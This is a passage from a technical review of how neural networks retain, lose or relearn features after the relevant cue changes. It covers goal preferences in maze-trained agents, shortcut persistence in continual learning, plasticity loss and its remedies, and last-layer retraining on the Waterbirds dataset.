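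When the two goals shared a feature, it hindered learning about the new feature. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on red crosses. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but made no strong difference otherwise.

These results are good evidence that early training affects later preferences, but weaker evidence that those preferences persist after a feature stops predicting reward. In the 108-agent analysis, the new goal was the only object in the second-stage mazes, so training never penalized an agent for still preferring blue diamonds. The same was true of the yellow square that disappeared. The weak learning about crosses resembles blocking. An agent that already heads for red objects reaches red crosses without learning much about their shape,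 and it has few failures to learn from.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected any single case. Comparing many pairs of goals partly makes up for this. All the agents used the same type of network and the same learning method, and the preference for shape over colour may be specific to that type of network.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden ("latent") numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

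In a simplified version, each number is the value of one feature, and the value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The chance p that the agent reaches a lone goal object rises with v:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Training increases p, plus a bonus for not being completely certain, whose size depends on a setting τ. The value of each feature of the goal then changes in proportion to

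(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p)

The change stops when v reaches 1/τ. In the full model, a saliency matrix also makes some features faster to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. With the fitted τ of about 0.70, training would stop when the agent reached its goal about 81% of the time.

Brown and Young acknowledge that they drew on the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The colour and the shape share a single shortfall, 1 − τv, just as cues in that rule share one error, and absent features do not change.

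Suppose τ is 1, every feature starts at zero and no feature affects another. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 0.5 each. An agent that has already trained on red diamonds starts the second stage with red at 0.5, so red and cross have to share only the remaining 0.5:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
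| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The example reproduces the main findings. The diamond keeps its value after the second stage, red becomes stronger, and the agent learns only half as much about the cross as it would have without earlier training.

Brown and Young measured how far each model's predicted choices were from the real ones, with lower numbers being better. They fitted some models to all 298 agents. As a harder test, they also fitted models to one-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage agents:

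| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that leaves out the first stage does much worse, which confirms that earlier goals matter. Information about the order of those goals adds little when the model has seen all the agents. Order may matter less than which goals an agent has had, but Brown and Young suggest that their model may also not fully capture the effects of order.

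The model cannot show whether old values would survive contrary evidence. Without a distractor, the value of an absent feature changes only through effects that spread from other features, so the predicted persistence is built into the model. With a distractor, the model's equations lower the value of the distractor's features.

### Methods that prevent forgetting

Some methods prevent catastrophic forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Others, called *replay*, mix stored or artificially generated examples from the old task into the new training data. Both could also preserve a model's reliance on a shortcut feature. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, tested this by following a biased task with an unbiased one. In the first task of one dataset, 99% of the training pictures were in colour for half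 of the classes, and 99% were in greyscale for the other half. In the second task, which had new classes, colour had no relation to the answer. After training, Lee and colleagues switched second-task test pictures between colour and greyscale and counted how many right answers became wrong.

Even with plain fine-tuning, a biased first task made networks rely more on colour in the second. This differs from the result with the random yellow square, perhaps because colour affects the whole picture and is harder to unlearn than a response to one small patch. The bias also carried over in an experiment with watermarks. With plain fine-tuning, it did not visibly carry over in an experiment with faces, where gender had predicted age in the first task and the question was the same in both tasks. Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to a relevance shift.

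The methods against forgetting mostly carried over more bias than plain fine-tuning did, and the effect grew as the experimenters tuned them to protect old knowledge more strongly. This is the best evidence that such methods preserve shortcuts. One would expect this from their design, because the shortcut helped on the old task and a method built to preserve old accuracy cannot distinguish the unwanted shortcut from the rest of what the network learned.

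The usual measures of forgetting have the same weakness. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that they rarely separate useful adaptation from a harmful loss of old skills. A network that correctly drops a shortcut may do worse on old examples where the shortcut worked, which the measures would record as forgetting. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that standard tests of continual learning also don't check for reliance on shortcuts.

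Lee, Jung and Moon propose retraining only the network's final layer after the last task, using a small set of stored examples balanced so that the shortcut does not predict the class. This always reduced the bias, with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

Gu and Shi designed a measure of this kind of rigidity, the Einstellung Rigidity Index. Its name comes from the psychological term for a habit that stops people from finding a better solution. The index compares a network that has trained on an earlier task with one that starts from scratch on the new task, and consists of three numbers:

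- *Adaptation delay* is how many more passes through the new data the experienced network needs to reach a chosen accuracy, such as 60%. A negative number means that it gets there sooner.
- *Performance deficit* is the final accuracy of the fresh network minus that of the experienced one.
- *Relative suboptimal feature reliance* compares how much each network benefits from the suspected shortcut. For each network, Gu and Shi take its accuracy with the shortcut visible and subtract its accuracy with the shortcut hidden. They then subtract the fresh network's result from the experienced network's.

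An experienced network is a concern if it learns faster, does at least as well in the end and depends more on the shortcut, because its good performance would then make its reliance on the wrong feature hard to notice.

Gu and Shi applied the index to their experiment with the magenta square, which used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups. The square measured 4 by 4 pixels and marked every picture in two of the four second-stage groups. These are the average results over four runs for the two groups with the square, in percentages for accuracy and percentage points for the other columns:

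| Training | Accuracy with square | Accuracy with square hidden | Performance deficit | Relative reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage only | 62.8 | 60.8 | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.0 | 69.5 | 2.8 | −11.5 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 60.6 | 69.1 | 2.2 | −10.5 |
| Limits on the direction of weight changes | 60.2 | 69.4 | 2.6 | −11.2 |
| Replay of stored examples | 60.1 | 67.6 | 2.7 | −9.5 |
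| Replay of generated examples | 38.1 | 50.2 | 24.7 | −14.1 |

Experienced networks usually learned faster where the comparison was possible, although the result depended on the target accuracy. The network with generated examples did not reach 60% accuracy within the 50 passes allowed.

The paper contradicts itself about the performance deficit. One passage of its results gives an average of −0.11 for most methods, which would mean that the experienced networks did better, but the table and the abstract give positive deficits. The table is more likely to be right, because its deficits match its accuracies. For plain fine-tuning, for example, the deficit is 62.8 − 60.0 = 2.8 points. The deficits for the two kinds of replay are several times the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.8 points for stored examples and 2.3 for generated ones. The other three deficits are less certain, with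 standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.6 points.

The square helped only the fresh network and impaired the others. Gu and Shi conclude that this pattern does not indicate Einstellung rigidity. The design could not test persistence, because no earlier feature stopped working. The square also looked the same in both of its groups, so it could not help a network tell them apart. Plain fine-tuning gave almost the same results as three of the four methods for preventing forgetting, so there is little sign that those methods caused the sensitivity to the square.

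### One shortcut after another

The shortcut can also change from one stage to the next. Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, trained networks on computer-generated pictures of four objects. The correct answer was always yes if a picture contained a sphere and a small cube, and no otherwise. In the first task, every yes picture also contained a blue object and no other picture did. Metal objects predicted the answer in the same way in the second task, and large objects did in the third. In the stricter of two versions, blue objects could still appear in later tasks but no longer predicted the answer.

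A standard image network trained in the ordinary way on one task after another scored 100% on each new task, but about 49% on the old ones and 50% on pictures without any shortcut, which is no better than guessing. It had apparently dropped each shortcut for the next, and it never learned the rule that held across all the tasks. Penalizing weight changes made no difference, and replaying 100 stored pictures raised accuracy on shortcut-free pictures only to 51%.

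Busch and colleagues found the strongest sign of an effect of early training when they kept all the old pictures and added each new task's pictures to them. By the third task, the network was training on the same pictures as one that had seen all three tasks from the start, but it scored 73% on pictures without a shortcut, compared with 96% for the other network. The early shortcuts had made the real rule harder to learn, even though the full set of pictures contained evidence against each shortcut.

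This could be due to persistence, learned inattention to the real rule or a general loss of plasticity, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. The effect also depends on the network. A second model, which first identified the objects and their properties, scored about 70% with either order of training.

### A new feature beside a working shortcut

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, studied a case closer to learned inattention in *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of some training examples without retraining from scratch. They constructed data in which a shortcut always predicts the answer. An XOR rule also predicts it, except in a small group of examples where the rule is reversed. This group's inputs are larger, so its effect exactly cancels the rule's effect in the other examples, and a network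 trained on all the data never learns the rule.

Deleting that small group makes the XOR rule useful. Dolgova and colleagues proved that a fresh network trained on the remaining data comes to rely mainly on XOR. An update to the old network may not have this result. One common method trains the network on random labels for the deleted examples, sometimes together with ordinary training on the rest. If ε is the deleted share of the data, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the new rule's strength then approaches

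(1 − ε) / 2ε

When the deleted share is 1%, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong. Another method, which increases the network's error on the deleted examples, eventually reaches the same balance as the fresh network but can take almost as long as training from scratch.

The old shortcut still works after the deletion, so the network isn't making mistakes that would force it to change, much as in the error-free variant of the insect example. The theorems also cover particular unlearning methods, not ordinary training on the remaining data alone. They show that a network can fail to learn a useful feature during an update, but not how long it keeps using a feature that has stopped working.

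### The most direct test of persistence

The most direct test would be to train a deep network on pictures like those in the insect example, with wings and antennae always visible. Only the wings would predict the correct answer in the first stage, and only the antennae in the second, when the wings would vary at random. The possible answers would stay the same. Every few updates, the experimenter would change only the wings in a set of test pictures and count how many of the network's answers changed, then do the same with the antennae. This would show how long the network kept relying on wings and when it began to use antennae.

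The test would need several comparisons. A fresh network trained only on the second stage would show how hard the antennae rule is to learn. Another network could first learn a rule based on body pattern, with wings and antennae both irrelevant. If it recovered just as slowly, the delay would not be specific to wings. In a third comparison, the relevant feature could change from wings to one the network had never seen, which would separate persistence from learned inattention, as in card sorting.

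Even when changing the wings no longer changes the network's answers, the network may retain some of the old rule. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) warns that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden, since brief training on a few old examples sometimes restores it. To check, the experimenter could train the network on the wing rule again at the end and see whether it learns the rule faster than a new network does.

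No published experiment on deep networks appears to combine all of this. The experiment with the random yellow square is close, but the classes changed and the experimenters measured reliance only at the end. The face experiment by Lee, Jung and Moon kept the same question, but it also compared networks only after training, and no previously irrelevant feature became the relevant one. Busch and colleagues offered a new shortcut whenever an old one failed, so their networks could recover without learning the real rule.

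The mazes would need only a small change. After an agent had learned to reach blue diamonds, it would train to reach red crosses, with a blue diamond in every maze as a distractor. Each detour to the diamond would now reduce its score. The latent policy gradient model predicts that the agent's preference for blue and for diamonds would weaken. Brown and Young trained agents with distractors but left those agents out of their analysis of persistence.

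## General loss of the ability to learn in long training

A network that is slow to use antennae after the switch might have become slow to learn anything, a general decline called loss of plasticity. A network that has only learned to ignore antennae should still learn quickly about a feature that is new to it, such as leg length, whereas one that has lost plasticity should be slow with both.

Researchers use the term "plasticity loss" for two kinds of decline, which *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes. A network may get worse at reducing its error on new training data, or it may fit that data well but do worse on examples it has not seen. In both cases, researchers usually compare the network with a fresh one that starts from random weights.

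### From warm starts to thousands of tasks

A company that receives new data every day could save a lot of computing by continuing to train yesterday's model, which is called a *warm start*. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training classifiers on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the whole set. Other classifiers trained on the whole set from random weights. The warm-started networks fitted the training pictures just as well but usually did worse on new ones:

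| Model and optimizer | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| One-layer model, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so no feature had stopped predicting the answer. Even a few passes through the first half hurt the model's later performance. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap with a model trained from scratch, but training then took about as long as starting again, and the final weights were very different from the warm-start weights.

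Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in agents that learn from reward. They call it *primacy bias*, meaning that an agent overfits to early experience in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The agent still had not recovered almost a million steps later.

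An agent like this might fail because it collects poor data, much as people in the bee task miss evidence by avoiding bees. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a fresh agent of the same kind. The fresh agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the first agent failed because it could no longer learn from them.

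Psychologists had reported a loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) how severe it can become in modern networks over long sequences of tasks. In one experiment, each task was to tell apart two classes of ImageNet pictures, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures, was tested on 200 others and then moved on to a new pair of classes. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was at best slightly better than that of a network with a single layer of weights.

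In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in groups of five, and kept training on the old classes as new ones arrived. It did better than a network retrained from scratch until it had about 40 classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using a standard learning method. With floor friction held constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

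Loss of the ability to learn usually builds up over many tasks, so it is unlikely to explain why a network recovers slowly from one relevance shift. The warm-start gap can appear after a single change of data, but it concerns accuracy on unseen examples, and in the insect example the network sees all eight possible insects.

Language models can lose plasticity too, though in one careful test the effect was small. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell.

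The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights only after the seventh. Larger models at first benefited from the other languages, by more than 1.5% for the largest, before the trend reversed. The delay grew more slowly than model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that size alone can prevent the loss. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and the relationship between size and delay might not hold for larger ones.

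### Four proposed causes

With plain gradient descent, a network that has trained for a long time differs from a fresh one only in its weights. Researchers have therefore looked for useful properties that random starting weights have and trained weights lack. (Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients, which can mislead it when the data change.)

One such property is that nearly all the units are active. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each unit a score:

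score = average size of the unit's output / average size of output in its layer

A unit is *dormant* if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0.1. In the worst case, a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example. Gradient descent then changes neither its outgoing nor its incoming weights, because the correction to each outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, and no correction passes back through the inactive unit to its incoming weights.

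Sokar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. In agents playing Atari games, dormant units generally stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the score.

Dormant units could make a discarded feature hard to recover if only they carried it to later layers. But gradient descent can connect antennae to other units in the first layer, as long as those units are active.

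A second explanation is that weights grow during training, which makes each update less effective. Many networks contain *normalization layers*, which rescale the activity inside the network. In a fully normalized network, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Each step is then half as large and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is only a quarter of what it was. The *effective learning rate* captures this:

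effective learning rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

Adam's updates depend little on the size of the gradient, so with Adam the formula divides by the size of the weights only once. Dohare and colleagues tracked weight growth by averaging the absolute values of the weights. They suggest that large weights may also slow learning by making the error much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. Weight growth could delay the recovery of antennae, but it would also delay learning about a new feature.

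The third proposed cause, a collapse of the internal representation, comes closest to the loss of a single feature. A layer with hundreds of units may respond to its inputs in only a few independent ways. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the *effective rank*:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the layer's activity that lies along its k-th independent direction. The sum is the same entropy that Blanco and Sloutsky calculated for people's gaze. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. If the antennae value lies along one of the weak directions, it hardly reaches the later layers.

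*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) traced a related problem to the network's weights. A layer's weights amplify some combinations of inputs, called directions, more than others. The *singular values* of the weight matrix measure this amplification. Corrections passed back through the layer during training are multiplied by the same values, so corrections along weak directions become small. When Kastner and colleagues trained an image network on random labels, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last.

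They then tested whether this imbalance slows learning. They started networks with a chosen number of strong directions and made the rest about 100,000 times weaker. The fewer strong directions a network had, the more steps it took to learn a set of handwritten digits. They also proved that in a simplified two-layer network, the time needed to learn a new task that depends on the weakest directions grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the imbalance. The delay from multiplying small weights in the insect network has the same logarithmic form.

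But a network can have a high effective rank and still have lost a particular feature. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a network with 100 possible inputs and an effective rank of 98. Its internal layer responds identically to two inputs that require opposite answers in the new task. Gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate, whereas a sufficiently wide random network can remove most of the error in one step.

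The construction is artificial, partly because the output weights are exactly zero, but it separates the general condition of a network from its ability to learn one distinction. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the strength and consistency of the gradient on the new task itself. In their experiments, this measure predicted more reliably than rank which networks would learn well. *Local Redundancy* (2026) instead measures how much a network's error falls when it trains on random labels, and reports that this predicts later performance better than existing measures do.

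The last explanation concerns *curvature*, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) summarises earlier work in which long training left fewer curved directions for learning to use. Researchers measure this by the rank of the *Hessian*, a table of how the gradient for each weight changes with every other weight. In a network with three or more layers, a discarded feature can cause this loss of curvature if all its weights are near zero.

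Other researchers blame excessive curvature. High curvature in one direction forces training to use small steps, which slows progress in the other directions. A network can have both problems at once, so a change in curvature does not by itself identify the cause.

### Remedies as tests of the causes

If dormant units cause the decline, reviving them should prevent it. Sokar and colleagues revived them with a method called ReDo, which regularly gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. On 17 Atari games, agents with ReDo kept improving when they made more updates per step, while the performance of ordinary agents collapsed.

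The method has been less successful elsewhere. In a preliminary comparison on the walking ant, Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo combined with weight decay did worse than weight decay alone. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that resetting individual units generally did little to improve accuracy on unseen pictures. Dormant units are probably one cause of plasticity loss, but not the main one in every network.

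Dohare and colleagues tested several remedies on 800 tasks in which a network recognised handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Weight decay stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, which is evidence that weight growth is a cause. It did not eliminate the loss, and more units died and the effective rank continued to fall.

*Shrink and perturb*, a method from Ash and Adams, did better. It multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. It almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on the digit tasks, even though the network's effective rank was lower than under ordinary training, so a low effective rank is not enough to cause the problem. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, produced more plasticity loss than ordinary training although weight size, dead units and effective rank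 were all similar, so these three measures cannot fully explain the loss.

Weight decay kept the ant's weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour. It also shrinks the weights for unused features, so a network could remain good at learning in general but become slower to relearn the antennae feature.

Pulling weights back toward their random starting values should avoid this problem, since the starting weights usually give antennae some effect. But constant pulling can interfere with learning. Han and colleagues tried such a method, and it learned more slowly than their own, most clearly on two of three image datasets.

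*Continual backpropagation*, which Dohare and colleagues developed, resets a few of the least useful units during ordinary training. It calculates a unit's usefulness as a running average of

size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

The method gives new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and does not reset them again for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and the network showed no loss of plasticity. The network also kept learning well through 5,000 pairs of ImageNet classes. The method kept weights small, units active and the effective rank high, so its success does not show which of these mattered most.

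The method measures a unit's usefulness only on current data, so it may reset units that an old task would need again. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address forgetting. However, these resets might be an advantage when a discarded feature becomes relevant. While antennae are irrelevant, units that carry only the antennae value contribute little and are likely to be reset. Their replacements have random connections to all the features, including antennae, so if antennae begin to matter, the outgoing weights of these units can start growing at full speed.

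Resetting more of a network restores more of its ability to learn but erases more of what it has learned. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of an agent's network, or the whole network if it was small, and kept the agent's stored experience. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised the typical score from 501 to 656 with one learning method and from 569 to 762 with another. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from its stored experience. Deleting that experience at each reset as well greatly harmed performance.

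Two methods from 2026 try to restore plasticity while keeping more of what the network has learned. FIRE replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one that amplifies all its directions equally. SingularClip makes a smaller change, moving only the singular values outside a chosen range. If the range is 0.5 to 2, for example, it raises a singular value from 0.001 to 0.5, lowers another from 5 to 2, and leaves a value of 1 unchanged.

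Han and colleagues tested FIRE on networks that trained first on 10% of a picture collection and then on all of it. FIRE was the best method on two of three collections and came second to a method called DASH on the third. When the pictures arrived in stages, accuracy barely dropped after FIRE changed the weights but fell sharply after a full reset. FIRE also helped a small language model that had trained on Wikipedia articles learn a larger mixture of text. A full reset did worse than no intervention there because it threw away so much useful knowledge.

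Kastner and colleagues compared SingularClip with six alternatives on five sequences of picture tasks. It kept training accuracy highest overall and beat methods that limit only the largest singular value. This supports their view that both weak and overly strong directions cause plasticity loss. SingularClip also beat resets on simulated movement tasks. But when agents made only one update per step and lost little plasticity, they did better without either intervention.

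Neither paper fully measured the loss of old skills. Han and colleagues assumed that past data remained available, and Kastner and colleagues measured how well networks learned their current task. Both methods strengthen weak directions without changing which inputs those directions respond to, so they should help a network recover a discarded feature if some trace of it remains. Confirming this would require an experiment on a single feature.

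### Grokking and larger updates

In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, becomes accurate on new ones. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose that the same process can overcome primacy bias. A network replaces the features that let it memorise when it groks, much as it has to replace features it learned earlier when the data change. Both require updates large enough to change the network's internal layers.

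They tested the first part with a small transformer that learned addition modulo 117, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 117. They trained it on 20% of the possible pairs of numbers. With a low learning rate, it memorised these pairs without learning the general rule. Raising the rate to 0.01 led it to solve the remaining pairs, even after several hundred thousand steps, but 0.001 was too low. In one version of the network, large updates were not enough, and they also had to reduce the size of the inputs to its attention layer.

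Lyle and colleagues then applied the idea to warm starts. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10, then raised the learning rate again and continued training on the full set. When they also prevented the weights from growing, the networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much data they had started with. Without that limit, a similar rise in the learning rate changed the internal layers less and left a gap in final accuracy.

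This is good evidence that small effective updates contribute to the warm-start problem. But the experiments measured how much the internal layers changed overall and did not track any particular feature, so they cannot show whether larger updates would restore a discarded feature. Some Atari agents became unstable at high learning rates, and they did best when the experimenters raised the rate repeatedly early in training and then kept it low.

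### Gradual and abrupt change

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly, but many real-world changes are gradual. Liu and Mou give the example of the word "sick", which has gained a positive meaning while keeping its old one. To test whether abruptness matters, they trained networks on sequences of tasks and varied how suddenly each task replaced the last.

In one sequence of tasks, a four-layer network had to memorise random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, with new labels in each task. When the labels switched abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after about 50 tasks. In a gradual version, each old label changed first into an even mixture of all the labels and then into the new label. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when each step covered 2% of the transition, but making the transition in two large steps helped much less.

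Gradual change also helped a small language model learn a series of ciphers. Examples from the new task slowly replaced examples from the old one. Liu and Mou's mathematical explanation is that if the task changes slightly, the best weights also move only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them. Their proof assumes that the network starts near a good solution and that each change is small and regular.

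These results suggest that benchmarks with abrupt switches exaggerate how much plasticity a network would lose in a slowly changing world. Liu and Mou recommend that future benchmarks control how abrupt the changes are. The loss also depends on the kind of task. When they abruptly scrambled the pixels of handwritten characters instead of changing the labels, test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks.

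Gradual change does not always protect a network, though. Dohare and colleagues gave small networks a task in which one input at a time occasionally flipped while the rule stayed the same. The networks' error fell at first but later rose with all six types of unit tested. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found some plasticity loss even when language models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages. The label-blending method may also be unusually helpful, because it makes the old answers uninformative before introducing the new ones.

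A gradual shift in relevance could even make a newly useful feature harder to learn, because the old one still works most of the time. While antennae determine the label for only 10% of insects and wings determine it for the rest, training pushes a one-layer network toward antennae only a tenth as strongly as it would just after an abrupt switch. The network may still be fully able to learn, but for a while training does little to reduce its use of wings.

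## Deployed models whose weights no longer change

A model with fixed weights cannot recover from a relevance shift, so its developers have to repair it. How hard that is depends on what the network learned before training stopped. If the network represents the newly relevant feature but relies on it too little, changing a few weights may be enough. If the feature is missing, the developers have to retrain much more of the network.

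Most research on this question uses image classifiers that rely on a shortcut feature. Researchers train a classifier on pictures where the shortcut usually works, then stop training and test it on pictures where the shortcut often fails.

### Birds on land and water

The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, the set of pictures on which Fazla and Hashemi's classifier learned the background before the bird. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which the makers of the set pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. About 95% of the birds in the training set have a matching background:

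| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. This is a covariate shift, because the bird itself still determines the label. But for a classifier that relies on the background, it has much the same effect as the switch in the insect example.

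Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained a standard 50-layer network on these pictures. It correctly classified 99.6% of landbirds on land but only 72.9% of waterbirds on land. Researchers call the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background the *worst-group accuracy*, which can be low even when the average is high. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a similar network whose worst-group accuracy was 74.9%, although its average was 98.1% when they weighted each combination by its share of the training set.

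Both networks must have relied partly on the birds, because a classifier that used only the background would have misclassified every waterbird on land.

### Missing or unused

To find out how much such networks know about birds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on birds against a plain grey background. They compared networks from three versions of the training set, which differed in how often the background matched the bird:

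| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training data for the network in the last row included no birds on the wrong background, so the network could have classified every training picture by background alone. It still recognised birds about as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It had learned features of the birds themselves, but the background had more influence on its classifications.

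All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. They may therefore have had useful bird features before training on Waterbirds, in which case the experiment shows only that the shortcut did not erase those features. A network that starts from random weights gives a harder test because it has no such features at the start.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The bottom picture always determined the label, but the top one, a handwritten 0 or 1, was easier to recognize and served as a shortcut. When the top picture matched the label in every training example, the network got 0% right on pairs where the two pictures disagreed.

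They then trained a *linear probe*, a classifier with a single layer of weights, to identify the bottom picture from the network's last internal layer. The probe was highly accurate when the bottom picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It was much less accurate when the bottom picture was a car or a truck, unless at least 1% of the training pairs had broken the shortcut. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem that an almost perfect shortcut keeps a network from learning a harder rule.

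A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a feature, but not that the network learned it during training. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. This is possible because random weights can mix the inputs without destroying the information in them. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with another baseline and concluded that their networks had learned something about the bottom picture.

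### Retraining the last layer

If a feature is present but unused, its makers can repair the network cheaply. The last layer of a classifier computes a score

score = Σ wₖ hₖ

where hₖ is the activity of unit k in the last internal layer and wₖ is the weight on that unit. Kirichenko and colleagues threw away the weights wₖ and kept the rest of the network as it was. They then fitted new weights on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

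In the insect example, suppose wings reach the last layer at strength 1 and antennae at strength 0.1. The old last layer has a weight of 4 on wings and 0 on antennae. After the switch, a new last layer with a weight of 0 on wings and 40 on antennae would be as confident as the old one and always right. If antennae reached the last layer at strength 0, no choice of last-layer weights would help.

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This drop is expected because the background had helped with most of the pictures that dominate the average. A leading method that trains the whole network and uses background labels for every training picture reached 91.4% on the worst group.

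The same repair worked on other data, though less well on text. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47% to 88% for judging hair colour in photographs, where gender was the shortcut. It rose from 56% to 70% for recognising toxic comments, and from 66% to 75% for judging how two sentences relate. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in how the model weights the features, not in the features themselves.

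The repair depends heavily on the data for the new layer. Earlier work had suggested that retraining helps even on data with the same imbalance as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, separately for each stage of training. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy substantially only when the new data were more balanced than the old, and less balanced data made it worse. (On the sentence pairs, perfectly equal groups were not the best choice.)

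A new last layer can therefore still learn a shortcut. To prevent this, the makers of a deployed model would need to train the layer on labelled examples from after the relevance shift, or on enough older examples in which the two features disagreed. If they used data from the first 200 trials of the insect example, the layer would learn the wing rule again.

### Strong and weak features

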